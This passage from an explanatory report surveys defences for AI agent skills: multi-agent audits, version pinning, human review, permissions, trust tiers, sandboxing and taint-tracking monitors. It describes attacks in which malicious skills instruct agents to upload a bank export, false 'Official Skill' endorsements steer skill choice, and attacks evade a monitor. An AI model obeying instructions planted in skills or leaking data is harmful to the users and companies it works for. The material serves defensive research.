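Guo and colleagues address the two gaps they found in ClawHub's scans by dividing the audit among several agents. Their system, SkillProbe, has three stages, each of which is itself a skill.

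1. Agents check for malicious code, dangerous software dependencies and unreasonable permissions. If any one of them says to block the skill, the system blocks it.
2. One agent lists what the documentation says the skill can do, and another lists what the code can do. The system compares the two. If the bank-report skill's documentation mentions only reading files but its code also uses the network, the network access counts as an undeclared capability.
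3. An agent labels the risks in what the skill produces and in what it accepts. The system then looks for nine dangerous pairings, such as a skill that outputs sensitive data and another that sends its input over the network.

The labels in the third stage make it practical to look for dangerous combinations. Checking 200 skills against nine rules takes 1,800 steps, far fewer than checking all 19,900 pairs. The rules can't detect a type of combination that nobody has described.

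Guo and colleagues ran SkillProbe on the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub in March 2026. It approved 9.9 per cent without comment and 59.8 per cent with minor findings, and gave the other 30.4 per cent a conditional verdict. They say that over 90 per cent of popular skills failed a rigorous audit, but that figure includes the 59.8 per cent that SkillProbe approved with minor findings. Within this group, the more popular skills were no safer than the less popular ones.

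They also report that 499 risky skills form one connected network with 75,373 links, where a link means that two skills share a type of risk. Two skills that could each leak data are therefore linked even if no agent would ever use them together, so the network is weak evidence that attacks can spread from skill to skill.

SkillProbe's verdicts varied with the model it used. Of the same 20 skills, it gave a conditional verdict to nine with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one with GPT-5.2-Codex. Guo and colleagues had no independently labelled skills to compare these verdicts with, so their results don't show which model's verdicts were right, or how often SkillProbe misses an attack.

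### Signing and version pinning

A digital signature protects against a skill being altered on its way to the user, but a hostile publisher can still sign a harmful skill.

*Version pinning* means installing one exact version and keeping it until someone decides to change it. The strictest form records a fingerprint of the files. If a company approves the bank-report skill in March and its author adds a harmful step in April, the new files don't match the recorded fingerprint, and the company's agents keep using the March version. They also miss any security fixes in later versions. Pinning doesn't protect against material that the skill fetches while it runs, such as a report template from a web address that has changed owners.

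Holzbauer and colleagues found a weakness that pinning would help to fix. Skills.sh and the SkillsDirectory command-line tool download skills from GitHub instead of keeping their own copies. If a publisher renames or abandons a GitHub account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and put different files at the same address. This was possible for seven repositories that held 121 listed skills, one of which had 2,032 recorded downloads. The researchers registered the account names themselves so that attackers couldn't, and recommended that registries distribute their own copies, as ClawHub does.

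### Human review

Someone reviewing the bank-report skill has to read SKILL.md, every script and reference file, and the list of pre-approved tools. They also have to look up each outside address and software library, and judge whether every step belongs in a skill for writing bank reports. People can recognise a rule that makes no sense for their company, which a scanner can't do without access to the company's procedures. But they may miss a harmful step if it is a single sentence among several pages of ordinary instructions.

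Experts don't always agree on whether a skill is malicious. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. They agreed that 95 were malicious, judged 34 harmless and classed the other 28 as risky or of unclear intent. Counting only those 95 would lower the share of malicious skills in the original audit from 0.16 to 0.10 per cent.

If a review takes 15 minutes (an illustrative assumption), reviewing one million skills would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 140 people. Reviewing only the skills that people use is far more practical. The 12,000 skills that account for 94 per cent of installations on skills.sh would take 3,000 hours, less than two years' work for one person. Scanning can also reduce the work. In the base-rate example, reviewing the 590 flagged skills would take about 148 hours and could uncover 95 malicious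 ones.

A review covers only the version the reviewer read. If each of those 12,000 skills changed four times a year and every version needed a full review, the work would grow to 12,000 hours a year. Reading only the changes would be quicker, but a new sentence that looks harmless may be dangerous when combined with an old one.

After ClawHavoc, several South Korean technology companies blocked OpenClaw entirely, and Belgium's Centre for Cybersecurity and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued emergency advisories.

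People may also check less carefully once a skill seems to work. In *SKILLLENS*, Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people with relevant experience the history of a web-search skill and up to 40 minutes to find a problem, revise the skill and test the result. Half used SkillLens, a tool that links each change in a skill to the tasks it affected, and half used ordinary tables, records and a chat assistant. Nine of the 10 people in each group finished, in a median of 26 minutes with SkillLens and 32 minutes without it.

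The SkillLens users checked whether a revision had made other tasks worse before they kept it. Several people in the comparison group kept a revision because it had fixed the task in front of them, although a larger problem remained. The study is only indirect evidence about security review, because it was about performance and no participant was looking for malicious instructions. It does suggest how a harmful step could get through a security review, since a poisoned skill may also fix the task in front of the reviewer. A single 40-minute session can't show whether people would keep checking an agent's revisions after months of good results.

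### Permissions and trust tiers

Permissions can limit the damage from a skill that nobody has recognised as malicious. If the bank-report skill can only read one folder and write to another, it can't send the export to a stranger, whether the instruction is in a script or in plain English. It can still produce a report with the wrong total, because it is allowed to write reports.

The allowed-tools field approves tools without forbidding others, so it doesn't restrict a skill to the tools listed. *SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a system modelled on Android app permissions. A skill declares what it needs, the software checks its permissions whenever an agent tries to use it, and an enforcement engine controls what the skill does while it runs. *SkillScope* (2026) checks individual actions against the user's request. A skill that can both write reports and email them could send an email only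 if the user's task allowed and required it. This is more precise than a fixed list of permissions, but it depends on correctly working out what the task requires.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, has issued guidance related to MCP. Badhe and Tiwari consider this kind of guidance subjective and administrative. A company can agree that a skill should have as little access as possible and still have no reliable way to tell whether its bank-report skill needs network access.

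The survey behind the four-part definition of a skill also proposes four tiers of trust:

1. **Metadata only.** The agent sees the skill's name and description.
2. **Instructions.** The agent can also read the instructions.
3. **Supervised execution.** The skill can cause actions, but the user approves each one or the skill runs in a restricted sandbox.
4. **Autonomous execution.** The skill can cause actions without separate approval, within limits set in advance and under monitoring.

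New skills from unknown authors would start in the first tier. A skill could move up after a record of good behaviour, and a single safety violation would move it down. This proposed system has not been tested, and a patient attacker could publish a skill that behaves well until it reaches the fourth tier.

The survey warns that the second tier offers real protection only if the harness blocks actions while the agent reads. Suppose an agent with its usual tools opens the bank-report skill just to see what it contains, and finds an instruction to upload the export. It may upload the export next, because reading an instruction can be enough to make a model follow it. The harness therefore has to withhold the tools or require separate approval to use them.

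The first tier also carries risk, since a description can influence which skill the agent chooses. Badhe and Tiwari gave a Gemini model five candidate skills for each request, one of them malicious. When the malicious skill's description contained a false endorsement, such as "Official Skill", the model chose that skill in 45.6 per cent of cases. A filter that removed such claims before the model saw the descriptions cut this to 8.7 per cent.

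### Sandboxing and monitoring

A sandbox enforces limits from outside the model, so they hold even if the model is deceived. It can give the bank-report skill a copy of one export and withhold passwords and network access. A harmful script could then damage only that copy and the report. A sandbox is less useful when the skill needs access to something valuable. If the skill has to log in to the bank, the sandbox must let it use the login and the connection, and a malicious skill could misuse both.

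The limits can also stop skills from doing legitimate work. A sandbox without a network connection would break every skill that looks up current information. Separate sandboxes would help stop one skill from passing data to another, but the spreadsheet skill needs the figures that the PDF skill has extracted. If all the skills in a session share one sandbox, they can exchange files freely, which also allows harmful combinations of skills.

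Monitoring can allow some of this exchange while watching where the data goes. Badhe and Tiwari tested a monitor that labels sensitive data and follows it from step to step, a method called *taint tracking*. If the agent reads the bank export, the monitor labels the contents as sensitive, and the label should carry over to the totals the agent extracts. Before each tool use, the monitor checks whether the agent has permission and whether labelled data is about to go to an untrusted destination, and it blocks the action if necessary.

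All the attacks in the test succeeded without the monitor, and 23 per cent succeeded with it. The monitor blocked 87 per cent of policy violations but tracked sensitive data correctly only 66.7 per cent of the time. To track data, it has to recognise the original information however the agent summarises or reformats it. Badhe and Tiwari did not measure how much legitimate work the monitor prevented in this test. A monitor that blocked every action would stop all the attacks, so the fall from 100 to 23 per cent doesn't by itself show that the system is practical.

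Monitoring also misses harm that breaks no rule. A monitor that checked for stolen data or forbidden tools would not have stopped the ClawHub skill that recommended financial products for a commission, because giving recommendations was its stated purpose.
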